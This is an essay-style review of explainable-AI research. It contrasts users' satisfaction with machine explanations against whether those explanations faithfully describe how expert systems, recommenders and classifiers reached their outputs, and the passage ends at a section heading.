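# User satisfaction with machine explanations, and whether those explanations are faithful

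## What counts as a justification, a faithful explanation and a satisfied user

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on how automated systems can show people the reasons for their outputs. These systems include the medical expert systems of the 1970s, film recommenders, credit-scoring models and chatbots. The reasons may be given as a sentence, a chart of the factors that counted towards the output, or a few similar cases. Researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use and respond to machines, have often judged such reasons by showing them to people and asking what they think.

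Researchers have claimed that people are more satisfied with a system that justifies its outputs. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, wrote that users are "overwhelmingly more satisfied" with such systems, citing a 2002 study of music recommenders by Rashmi Sinha and Kirsten Swearingen. Park, Kan and colleagues (2020), in *J-RECS*, likewise treat the gain in satisfaction as settled. Critics object that these studies record how people react to a justification but do not test whether it is true of the algorithm. Both claims can be right, since a justification might please its readers and also be accurate. The critics need not hold that machine explanations are generally false, only that a satisfaction score cannot show whether they are true.

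### Reasons to believe an output and reasons why it occurred

"Explanation" is the broadest of the terms. It covers anything a system shows a user to answer why it gave an output, whether or not the answer is true. Some authors use the word only for true accounts. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, reserve "explanation" for an accurate account of the decision process and use "rationalization" for the kind of account a human would give after taking the same action. The broad sense is more useful for evaluating experiments, because participants usually cannot tell which of the two they are reading.

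A justification is an explanation that gives grounds for accepting an output, whether or not those grounds played any part in producing it. *A Logic of Knowing Why* (2016) gives the example of a flagpole. Given the time of day and the place, the length of the pole's shadow justifies a belief about its height, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. For machine learning, *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) reports that Biran and McKeown distinguished the question of how a system arrived at a prediction from the question of why we should believe the prediction is correct. A justification answers the second question. The terms are used loosely, though, and *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* (2021) lists Biran and McKeown among those who treat "explanation" and "justification" as synonyms.

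A justification can draw on a model's real workings. Biran and McKeown generated sentences about share-price predictions that named a feature as evidence when its weight multiplied by its value pushed strongly towards the prediction. The J-RECS method of Park and colleagues instead assembles reasons from data such as purchase histories and product attributes. A designer can attach these reasons to the output of any recommendation algorithm because the method needs no access to the algorithm's workings, but for the same reason nothing ensures that they match the reasons the algorithm used.

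J-RECS produces post-hoc explanations, which a separate step or model writes after the output exists. Such explanations vary widely in how closely they depend on the system. Some methods fit a simple model to the complex one's behaviour on small variations of a single input. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that this approximation can be accurate near that input and misleading elsewhere. Other methods train a text generator to imitate explanations that people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that these explanations are not guaranteed to describe the model at all. They are equally wary of assuming, without testing, that a model designed for readability must yield true explanations.

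An explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly describes how the system produced its output, and plausible to the degree that it seems sensible and convincing to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on keeping the two apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still defines faithfulness in almost the same terms they used.

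Researchers have never settled on one term for faithfulness. Many write "fidelity", and some in human-computer interaction write "soundness". *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) uses "high-fidelity" and "faithful" interchangeably. It distinguishes "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that match to suit the reader. "Fidelity" can also mean, more narrowly, how often a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the original. This narrower sense can mislead, as a small example shows.

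### A loan refused for the wrong reason

Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about an applicant, each coded 0 or 1: postcode (1 for a favoured district) and income (1 for an income above some threshold). The model computes

score = 0.9 × postcode + 0.1 × income

and approves any score of 0.5 or more. An applicant with 0 on both scores 0. The lender refuses the loan and sends the message "your income is too low".

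We can check the message by changing one fact at a time. Raising the income to 1 lifts the score to 0.1, which still leads to a refusal, while changing the postcode to 1 lifts it to 0.9, which leads to an approval. There are only four possible applicants, so a table can list every case.

| Postcode | Income | Score | Model's decision | Decision if income were the real ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
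| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refuse | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | approve | approve |

Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but the stated reason is income, which never changes the model's decisions. The stated reason is plausible, since lenders do care about income, but it is unfaithful. "We refused you because of your postcode" would be faithful, though many applicants would find it hard to believe.

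The message is partly true, because income has a weight in the formula and a higher income would have raised the score a little. But it is wrong about why the answer was no, which is the one thing the applicant wants to know. Partly true explanations like this are one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more general reason. An explanation simpler than the model it describes must lose some information, so nearly every explanation would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

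A stand-in rule can have high fidelity in the narrow sense, meaning that it usually agrees with the model, and still give the wrong reason for the model's decisions. A rule that approves whenever income is 1 agrees with the model in two of the table's four rows. But real applicants are not spread evenly over the rows, because people with high incomes tend to live in the favoured district. If 95 out of 100 applicants have the same value for income and district, the rule agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time.

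An applicant who believes the message may spend a year raising their income, only to be refused again, and will never think to challenge the use of postcodes. Mittelstadt and colleagues relay a warning about this kind of substitution, in which a post-hoc explanation attributes a decision to an irrelevant or more acceptable feature. In their example, the acceptable feature is a postcode standing in for a legally protected trait. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. They use the example of a judge reading a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

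Anyone can audit the loan model by hand using its table. A large neural network has no such table, and its decision process cannot be observed directly, so researchers use indirect measures of faithfulness, which do not always agree.

### Satisfaction, trust and reliance

Satisfaction is a user's own rating of how good, sufficient or pleasing an explanation or a system is. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define explanation satisfaction more narrowly, as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. In their questionnaire, people rate statements that the explanation is satisfying, has enough detail and seems complete. The refused applicant could sincerely agree with all of them. Studies also measure satisfaction with different things. Biran and McKeown asked about the information on the screen, while Ehsan and colleagues asked people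 to rank the ways three robots expressed themselves.

Trust is a user's stated belief that the system can be depended on, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, in particular how often the user follows the system's output. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that XAI research has confused the two, and they give two studies as examples. Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased trust in a system for spotting fake hotel reviews, but they measured the percentage of cases in which people followed the system's output. Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale and reported that explaining a university admissions algorithm left trust unchanged. These results don't contradict each other, because only the second study measured trust as defined here.

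One common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which captures how far a person moves from a first guess towards the machine's suggestion:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone values a house at 200,000, sees the system's figure of 260,000 and settles on 230,000, their weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

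Trust affects reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the risk attached to the task. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally. Designers usually want appropriate reliance, which means that users follow the system when it is right and reject its output when it is wrong. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer works against this by making users more likely to accept the answer.

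### How a user study works

To learn whether explanations raise satisfaction, a researcher needs some participants who get none. A study that only compares kinds of explanation can show which kind satisfies users most, but not whether it satisfies them more than no explanation would. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, recommends including such a group. Even then, a difference in satisfaction could come from having more to read rather than from being given a reason, so some experiments add a group that reads random or empty explanations.

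In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, ideally assigned at random, and the researcher compares the groups. Just over 55 per cent of the studies in the survey use this design. They typically have at least around 30 participants, and one of the largest had 1,250 people across five conditions. About 30 per cent of the studies use a within-subjects design, in which every participant sees every version, and the rest mix the two. In the robot study by Ehsan and colleagues, which is within-subjects, 53 adults watched videos of three robots that moved identically through a field of obstacles. One robot gave human-sounding reasons, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed numbers. The researchers used 12 viewing orders so that no robot would gain from coming first or last.

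Within-subjects designs need fewer people because each participant rates every version, so a habit of rating everything highly cancels out. That makes them attractive when participants are scarce; Rong and colleagues mention studies with fourteen medical professionals and with five radiologists. However, seeing the versions together shows people what the experiment is about and invites a comparison that a real user, who meets only one version, would never make. The survey lists one study in which explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness within subjects but not between subjects. The within-subjects design may have been more sensitive, or seeing the versions side by side may have created the effect.

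Studies usually report satisfaction as an average rating on a five- or seven-point scale. Biran and McKeown had 33 annotators judge predictions for 487 stocks, each presented in four versions. On a scale of 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 2.54 for the bare prediction, 3.17 with a chart of the main factors, 3.21 with a written justification and 3.38 with both. The gains over the bare prediction were statistically significant, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The difference between the chart and the written justification was not significant.

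That last result does not show that charts and text are equally satisfying. When a difference is not significant, the data are consistent with no difference, but they may be just as consistent with a sizeable one. Suppose two groups of 30 people give ratings with a standard deviation of one point, and the true gap between the groups is half a point. An ordinary significance test will miss that gap about half the time. If the averages in such a study differ by 0.1, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gaps that the data leave open) runs from about −0.4 to 0.6. An average can also hide opposite preferences, and Biran and McKeown suggested that some of their annotators may have liked charts better and others text.

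To support a claim of equality, a researcher has to decide in advance what gap would be too small to matter, say 0.2 points, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that margin. With the same spread of ratings, this takes nearly 200 people per group even if the two averages are identical, and most XAI studies are much smaller. So a finding of no significant difference in satisfaction between true and false explanations is evidence that users cannot tell them apart only if the interval is narrow enough. Otherwise it shows only that the sample was small.

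## Experiments with expert systems that explained their advice

An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field using knowledge its builders collected from human experts. A team at Stanford University developed one of the best known, MYCIN, in the 1970s. A physician answered MYCIN's questions about a patient with an infection, and the program inferred which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended drugs. Much of its knowledge was in if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. For example, if an organism was gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and spherical, one rule gave evidence of strength 0.8 that it belonged to the genus Neisseria.

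### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history written by the MYCIN team, Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the program's current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realized that an English version would partly justify to physicians the questions MYCIN asked them.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program translated its rules into English. The programmers built every rule from a library of 60 elementary functions, each with an English template, and the program translated a rule by filling in the templates' blanks. New rules needed no separate text, because the English came from the same rule that did the reasoning.

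MYCIN also kept a "history tree", a record of the goals it had pursued, the rules it had tried and why any rule had failed. Typing WHY displayed the rule behind the current question, and typing WHY again moved up to the goal that the rule served. HOW moved down to the evidence for an intermediate conclusion. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. A physician who types WHY is told that the program is trying to determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection began outside hospital, there is therefore evidence of strength 0.8 for one family of bacteria. If the physician asks HOW the oxygen finding was established, MYCIN displays another rule. For the staining result, it replies that the physician supplied the answer in question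 11.

These explanations were faithful in a way few later ones have been, because each was a record of the computation. If the lender's model from the previous section had worked like this, the refused applicant could have asked how it reached its decision and seen the rule about postcodes. However, Scott and colleagues hand-coded the explanation routines' knowledge of the rule interpreter, the part of MYCIN that decided which rules to try and when. The routines did not read the interpreter's code, so a later change to it could have made some explanations false.

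Before a 1980 course on medical computing, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant from −2 to +2 (*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*). The physicians rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at an average of 1.42. They tended to think it unimportant that the system never make an incorrect diagnosis, which averaged −0.45. The sample probably leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the physicians had registered for the course and only 41 per cent of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. The survey also measured what physicians expected to want, not how they reacted to actual explanations.

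### Accurate traces that confused their readers

MYCIN's two commands became the basis of nearly all explanation facilities in expert systems over the next two decades, according to *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994). Researchers call this kind of explanation a trace. The complaints about traces came mostly from people who built expert systems, and they relied more on examples and informal trials than on experiments, though the examples are persuasive.

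*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) takes its example from a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program lowered the dose for patients who were unusually sensitive to the drug. When a user asked how it had allowed for an underactive thyroid, the program listed its steps. It had added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to a third list. Every step was accurate, but most were record-keeping that a physician would do without thinking, and the program never plainly stated that it was about to reduce the dose.

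A trace also left out the medical reason for a step. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One of them asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program's explanation routines could not have given that answer, because the programmers had used this medical knowledge to write the code but had not included it in the code. Swartout compared this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

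The MYCIN team found the same gap when they examined their program's poor answers. MYCIN could display a rule but not the mechanism that made it true, a serious limitation for students who did not already know the medicine. It also interpreted each question in isolation, although a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had come before. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues called it a very important early result that paraphrasing a program's chain of reasoning does not make it easy to follow.

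The traces from these early systems were faithful, but readers could not do much with them. Today's critics worry about the opposite problem, explanations that are useful but not faithful.

### Adding knowledge, or writing a separate explanation

Swartout's remedy was to give the computer the knowledge that the programmer had used. His system, XPLAIN, contained an automatic programmer that wrote the digitalis program from a store of causal facts and general principles, and kept a record of how it had done so. One principle was to reduce the dose if the patient had a finding that could cause the same dangerous change as the drug. XPLAIN searched its causal facts for such findings, identified high calcium and low potassium, and wrote code for each.

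When the finished program requested a patient's potassium level, a user could ask why. The old program's answer would have been, in effect, that it was checking sensitivities because that was a step in beginning therapy. The new program's answer was that low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous heartbeat disorder, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. XPLAIN also marked the record-keeping steps so that the explanation routines could leave them out.

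This explanation is a justification, and it is also faithful, though it describes why the program contains the step, while a trace describes the steps the program ran. The causal facts shaped the code, but the finished program does not use them when it calculates a particular patient's dose.

Swartout developed the approach further with Johanna Moore and others in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists fidelity first. Moore and Paris wrote that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning "in order to be trusted". To ensure this, the system must generate the text from the same knowledge it uses to solve problems. They ruled out text that a programmer writes in advance, because nobody can guarantee it will still be accurate after the program changes.

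The same system planned some of its explanations to persuade. In one example, it advises a programmer to replace one command with another. It has information on many differences between the two commands but mentions only the one relevant to keeping the code easy to maintain, a goal the programmer shares. It then defines a term that the programmer is not expected to know. Moore and Paris saw no conflict between persuasion and fidelity, and there need not be one if the system actually based its advice on the reason it selected. Their claim that people will trust only accurate explanations is a prediction about users, and they offered no experiment to support it.

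In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), Michael Wick and William Thompson dropped the requirement that an explanation follow the system's own reasoning. They argued that traces of that reasoning suited the engineers who maintain a system much better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation for users often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add other information. In their approach, the expert system runs unchanged. A separate process then builds a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion by looking for plausible connections between the parts of the reasoning it can observe. Wick calls this chain the "line of explanation", as distinct from the system's "line of reasoning". If the real strategy is too complicated for a user, he writes, the explainer could substitute one that is easier to understand.

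Wick defended this partly by comparison with people. Human experts do not remember every detail of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they reconstruct an account from partial memories and textbook knowledge. He suggested this freedom to reconstruct may be one reason human explanations are so good.

There is a reasonable case for reconstruction. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug mainly needs to know whether the recommendation is right, and a sound medical argument for it is useful evidence even if the program reached it another way. But Swartout wanted explanations to help a suspicious user discover that a rule of thumb had failed, or that someone was using the system outside its range. When the program is wrong, a plausible argument built backward from the conclusion may leave out the faulty step. In the loan example, an explainer with general knowledge of lending could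 easily connect a refusal to low income and never mention the postcode.

Neither remedy was easy to put into practice. Barzilay and colleagues reported that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like Swartout and Moore's, which required a lot of knowledge that the system did not need for its main job. Reconstruction meant doing much of the reasoning twice. As a compromise, Barzilay and colleagues proposed that a program for recommending computer security measures fill in a second store of knowledge, designed for explanation, as it reasoned. This store still simplified the reasoning, because it linked only two things at a time, while a single relation in the program's reasoning could link five, including a defence, its location and the damage it prevented.

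### Which explanations changed people's minds

By the mid-1990s researchers were testing explanations on users in controlled experiments. Several of them drew on the theory of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an everyday argument into six parts. The table shows these parts in an invented example, in which an auditor is checking whether a company has set aside enough money to cover customers who will never pay.

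| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | states the conclusion | The company has set aside too little. |
| Data | gives the facts behind the claim | Overdue invoices have doubled, but the reserve has not changed. |
| Warrant | licenses the step from data to claim | When overdue invoices rise, the reserve should rise too. |
| Backing | supports the warrant | The longer an invoice goes unpaid, the less likely the customer is to pay it. |
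| Qualifier | says how certain the claim is | Probably. |
| Rebuttal | names an exception | Unless the late payer is a government department that always pays in the end. |

A MYCIN-style trace shows the facts (the data) and the rule (the warrant), but not the justification for the rule (the backing), which Swartout's medical students were asking for.

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) used a model of argument of this kind to compare three types of explanation. A trace lists the steps that led to the conclusion. A justification, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, gives the rationale behind the steps. A strategy explanation describes the system's overall plan for solving the problem. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of an auditing system in a laboratory, and Ye and Johnson measured how the explanations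 changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed attitudes most.

The participants were professionals working on a task from their own field, so the result is more convincing than a similar one from students would be, but twenty people is a small sample for ranking three types of explanation. The more important limitation is that the expert system was simulated. No program had reasoned its way to the conclusions, so neither the justifications nor the traces had any reasoning to match. The experiment shows that auditors respond to a well-supported argument, but not whether they would respond less to one that misdescribed the system.

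Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other high-stakes fields where decisions depend on judgement and are hard to verify. That seems plausible, since people who cannot check an answer have to judge it by the argument for it. A convincing but false explanation of a system's reasoning could also go unnoticed for longest in these fields.

A larger experiment from the year before, reported in Everett's (1994) doctoral thesis, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, supports the same conclusion. In it, 260 students used a simulated system that matched products to manufacturing processes. Everett varied whether the explanations contained facts, a trace or a justification, and whether they appeared automatically or only on request. Facts helped to clarify, traces helped students to reproduce the reasoning, and justifications led them to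 endorse the conclusion. But most of the students' ratings of the system depended strongly on whether it gave justifications.

Justifications even influenced students' ratings of how easy the system was to use. A justification does not make a screen easier to operate, so it probably improved the students' general impression of the system, which then affected their other answers. A questionnaire item may therefore not measure only the property it names. Everett also found that having to press a single key could affect whether students looked at an explanation, and so indirectly affect what they thought of the system.

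Justifications may persuade people partly because of a general tendency that psychologists call the explanation effect, in which explaining why a conclusion might be true makes it seem more likely. This happens with false conclusions too, because people can usually think of reasons for them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1995 experiment by Swinney that applied the idea to expert systems. Swinney gave 41 professional auditors printouts from a real system that judged whether a bank's reserves against bad loans were adequate. The experiment compared how the system's explanations and ones the auditors wrote themselves affected agreement with the system. The worry was that a favourable verdict would make auditors less sceptical, when scepticism is a large part of their job. In that case, the greater acceptance that Ye and Johnson treated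 as a benefit of explanations would be harmful.

In 1999 Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments of this period, most of them on knowledge-based systems. They concluded that people use explanations when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. People tend not to use explanations that take too much effort to get, which fits Everett's result about the single key. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance and learning as well as their opinion of the system. A justification that contains true facts about medicine or auditing can teach its reader something whether or not the program used those facts.

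Gregor and Benbasat also predicted that explanations following Toulmin's model would be more persuasive and would increase trust, agreement, satisfaction and acceptance. But the model sets a standard for good arguments and doesn't require them to be faithful. Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues soon drew on the expert-system findings to argue for explanations in film recommenders, which base their predictions on other viewers' ratings rather than an expert's rules.

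## Experiments with recommender systems and classifiers that justify their outputs

Herlocker worked on MovieLens, a film recommendation website run by researchers at the University of Minnesota. It used collaborative filtering, which uses the ratings of people with similar tastes to predict how much someone will like a film. In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) broke the method into three steps. First, a user rates some films. The program then finds other users with similar ratings, called neighbours, and combines their ratings of a film the user has not seen into a prediction.

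A common formula for the last step is

prediction = user's average rating + sum of [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average)] / sum of similarities

Subtracting each neighbour's average corrects for people who rate everything high or everything low. Suppose Ana averages 3.5 stars. Ben, whose similarity to her is 0.9, averages 4 stars and gave the film 5. Cara, whose similarity to her is 0.6, averages 3.5 stars and gave it 3. The prediction for Ana is 3.5 + (0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 3.9 stars.

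A complete explanation would list three numbers for every neighbour, and a real system may use dozens of neighbours. The obvious simplification is a bar chart of the neighbours' ratings. The chart shows real inputs to the calculation but leaves out the similarities and averages, which can change the prediction. If Ben had given the film 3 stars and Cara 5, Ana would see the same chart, but the prediction would be 3.5.

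### Twenty-one explanations of one recommendation

In their first experiment, Herlocker and colleagues asked 78 MovieLens users to imagine they had a free evening and were thinking of going to the cinema. Each user saw one film recommendation with 21 different explanations and, for each, rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to go. The table gives the average ratings for four of the explanations and how each related to the calculation.

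| Explanation | Average rating | Relation to the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of neighbours' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad | 5.25 | Real ratings that the program used, without the weights |
| MovieLens has been correct for you 80 per cent of the time | 5.19 | None; the researchers made up the figure |
| The film stars one of your favourite actors | 4.92 | None; the program did not use actors |
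| No extra information | about 4.5 | – |

The grouped bar chart ranked first of the 21 explanations, and the statement about past accuracy ranked second. That statement was the only explanation not based on actual data. Users had no way of knowing this, so their ratings could not show that it was false. A good track record would be a sensible reason to follow a recommendation if it were real. Herlocker and colleagues were comparing kinds of explanation, and did not set out to test whether people respond differently to true and false ones. With 78 people, the two leading explanations could also easily differ by a few tenths of a point in either direction, so the scores don't show that an invented figure works as well as real ratings.

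The favourite-actor explanation is an even clearer case of an unfaithful justification. Liking an actor is a sensible reason to see a film, and the film may star that actor, but MovieLens would have made the same prediction with a different cast. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, note that users' responses to this explanation varied a lot, probably because actors matter more to some people than to others.

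Some explanations that disclosed more about the calculation did worse than no explanation. One was a complex graph showing how similar each neighbour was to the user and how they had rated the film. It reflected the formula more closely than the simple bar chart did, but scored slightly below the recommendation with no explanation. In this experiment, adding accurate detail about the algorithm could make an explanation less persuasive. But this was one graph, and a clearer drawing of the same information might have done better.

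*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, the paper by Biran and McKeown with the share-price experiment, describes these scores as measures of user satisfaction. But Herlocker and colleagues asked people how likely they were to see the film, which is closer to a measure of persuasion, because someone might be very satisfied with a chart of bad reviews and decide not to see the film.

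Herlocker and colleagues also made a general case for explanations that do not describe the algorithm. A designer may be unable to convey how a recommender works because the process is too complicated or the company wants to keep it secret. The designer can then treat the recommender as a black box and justify its output in other ways, such as by its past performance or by supporting evidence that played no part in the computation. This approach is close to Wick and Thompson's proposal for expert systems and has the same weakness, because evidence collected after the fact cannot help users find out that the recommender is wrong about their tastes.

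Designers have since built many recommenders that do something similar. Some train a text generator on customer reviews and present its output as the explanation. *FIRE* (2025) criticises this practice with examples from Tripadvisor, Amazon and Yelp data, where the generated texts are fluent but often consist of vague praise or opinions unrelated to the recommendation. A review records what one customer thought of a hotel, not why a program picked it for someone else, so even a generator that imitates reviews perfectly need not reflect the program's reasons.

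### Users wanted explanations that did not improve their choices

In the second experiment, MovieLens users could view explanations while using the site, and reported on films they went to see. Of the 97 people who completed an exit survey, 86 per cent wanted MovieLens to keep the explanations. This is good evidence that many users liked them, although people who complete an exit survey may be keener than other users.

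The explanations did not measurably improve the users' choices of film. Herlocker and colleagues could not conclude from this that explanations are useless for choosing films, because people choose films for many reasons other than a website's advice, and the resulting noise could hide a modest benefit. But a designer who had only the exit survey would have called the explanations a success, so researchers need to measure decisions separately from satisfaction.

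Experiments like these were a small part of the literature. For *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach searched four databases in August 2016 and selected 217 studies of explanations in expert systems, recommenders and other programs that give advice. They classed 101 as proposals for a new technique, 89 as descriptions of a tool, and only 22 as primarily evaluations of explanations, though papers in the other classes could also include a user test.

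### Bar charts that made books look better than they were

A recommender that persuades people to try things they then dislike will annoy its users, even if each explanation was appealing. Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, therefore distinguished two aims. An explanation serves promotion if it convinces the user to adopt the item, and satisfaction if it helps the user predict correctly how much they will like it. Most of the literature uses "satisfaction" differently. Bilgic and Mooney measured whether the explanations gave people accurate expectations, and did not ask how pleased people were with them.

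Their experiment used LIBRA, a program that recommended books. It compared three styles of explanation:

- The keyword style listed words associated with the book that had counted towards the recommendation.
- The neighbour style was a bar chart of how similar users had rated the book, like the winner of Herlocker's experiment.
- The influence style listed the books that the user had rated earlier and that had most affected the recommendation.

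The 34 participants received 53 recommendations in total. Bilgic and Mooney hid each book's title and author so that participants had to judge it from the explanation alone. After seeing each explanation, participants rated how much they expected to like the book. They then read about the book online, including reviews, and rated it again. The second rating stood in for their opinion after reading the book, because reading it would have taken too long. If an explanation gives accurate expectations, the two ratings should be close.

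The bar chart inflated the expected ratings by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The ratings people gave after seeing it were also almost uncorrelated with their later ratings, at −0.02 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. For the keyword style, the correlation was 0.34, which is weak but means that people who expected more from a book after seeing its keywords tended to like it more later.

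The correlations are less certain than the inflation. With 53 pairs of ratings, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.08 to 0.56 for the keyword style and −0.29 to 0.25 for the bar chart. Because these intervals overlap, the study gives only moderate evidence that keywords help people tell good books from bad ones better than the chart does.

The bar chart displayed real ratings that the program had used, but it still misled people. A collaborative filter recommends what a user's neighbours liked, so nearly all the recommended books will have charts with mostly high ratings. Someone who sees one of these charts naturally concludes that the book must be exceptional, when almost any other recommended book would have a similar chart. The charts are also too similar to help anyone rank the recommended books.

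So even an explanation that is faithful in what it says can give someone the wrong idea of what they will like. An unfaithful explanation can also be helpful. Accurate keywords about a book's subject would help a reader decide whether to read it even if the program had chosen it for some other reason. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which could help someone choose a film that a collaborative filter had recommended only because of other people's ratings. Comparing people's expectations with their later opinions is a better way to find out whether explanations help them than giving them a questionnaire, but neither method tests faithfulness.

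### Personalised explanations that people liked more

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims that an explanation in a recommender might serve:

- transparency, or explaining how the system works
- scrutability, or letting users tell the system that it is wrong
- trust
- effectiveness, or helping people to make good decisions
- persuasiveness
- efficiency, or helping people to decide faster
- satisfaction, which they define as ease of use or enjoyment

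Transparency is the closest of these aims to faithfulness. The aims can conflict, and Tintarev and Masthoff note that even transparency might reduce trust if users have little confidence in what they see of how the system works.

They ran four laboratory experiments on effectiveness and satisfaction, with staff and students as participants. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three kinds of explanation. A baseline explanation gave no features of the item, only something like its presence in a list of top-rated films. A general explanation described features such as genre or price. A personalised explanation described the features the participant had said mattered most to them, such as a favourite actor starring in the film. Participants rated how much they expected to like the item and how good the explanation was, both on seven-point scales, then rated the item again after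 learning more about it.

The table compares general and personalised explanations. The "gap" is the average absolute difference between the two ratings of an item, so a smaller gap means more accurate expectations.

| Experiment | Explanation rating, general | Explanation rating, personalised | Gap, general | Gap, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 46 people | 2.50 | 3.09 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
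| Films again, 33 people | 2.72 | 3.31 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Cameras, 47 people | 2.38 | 3.27 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| Short films, 48 people | 3.51 | 3.21 | 1.78 | 1.69 |

In the first three experiments, people preferred the personalised explanations but formed less accurate expectations from them than from the general ones. One possible reason is that mentioning a favourite actor raises people's hopes for a film, even though the actor may have only a small part. The camera experiment is the clearest case, because both the preference and the difference in accuracy were statistically significant. The preference was also significant in the first film experiment, but the difference in accuracy was not significant in either of the first two film experiments.

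Participants could also answer that they had no opinion of an item, and the gaps leave these answers out. In the camera experiment this happened for 16.7 per cent of the first ratings with general explanations but only 1.6 per cent with personalised ones, so the general explanations may look better than they were. They still do better if we count every such answer as an error of three points, the most that someone could be wrong by after choosing the middle of the scale. The gap is then about 1.45, against 1.90 for personalised explanations. The general explanations lose their advantage only if we count each missing answer as an error of six points, the largest possible. The missing answers therefore probably don't fully explain the camera result.

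In the first three experiments, participants learned more about items by reading Amazon reviews, which tend to be favourable. In the fourth, Tintarev and Masthoff had people watch short films of 3 to 30 minutes, and the preference for personalised explanations disappeared. Participants' comments suggest this was because many of the explanations named actors and directors they had never heard of, including cartoon voice actors. People seem to like personalised explanations only when the information means something to them.

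The baseline explanation, which stated whether the film was in a list of the top 50 short films, had the lowest average rating in this experiment, 2.55, and the smallest gap, 1.09. After reading it, people had no opinion of the film 29 per cent of the time, and many of the others chose the middle of the scale. Someone who always answers 4 out of 7 can't be wrong by more than three points, even if they know nothing about the film. The small gap is therefore probably not another case of the least popular explanation being the most useful.

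*Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) cites these experiments for the finding that personalised explanations "can increase satisfaction while reducing measured decision effectiveness". This summary is fair if "can" means only that the effect is possible, since the significant loss of effectiveness compared with general explanations comes from one experiment with 47 people. Tintarev and Masthoff claim more than their data support when they write that personalisation was clearly detrimental in most cases.

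None of the four experiments used a real recommender. Tintarev and Masthoff selected items at random from a fixed set so that people would judge poor items as well as good ones. An explanation could describe a film accurately or inaccurately, but there was no algorithm for it to describe, so the experiments, like Ye and Johnson's study of a simulated system, could not have detected whether people respond to faithfulness.

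### People as recommenders

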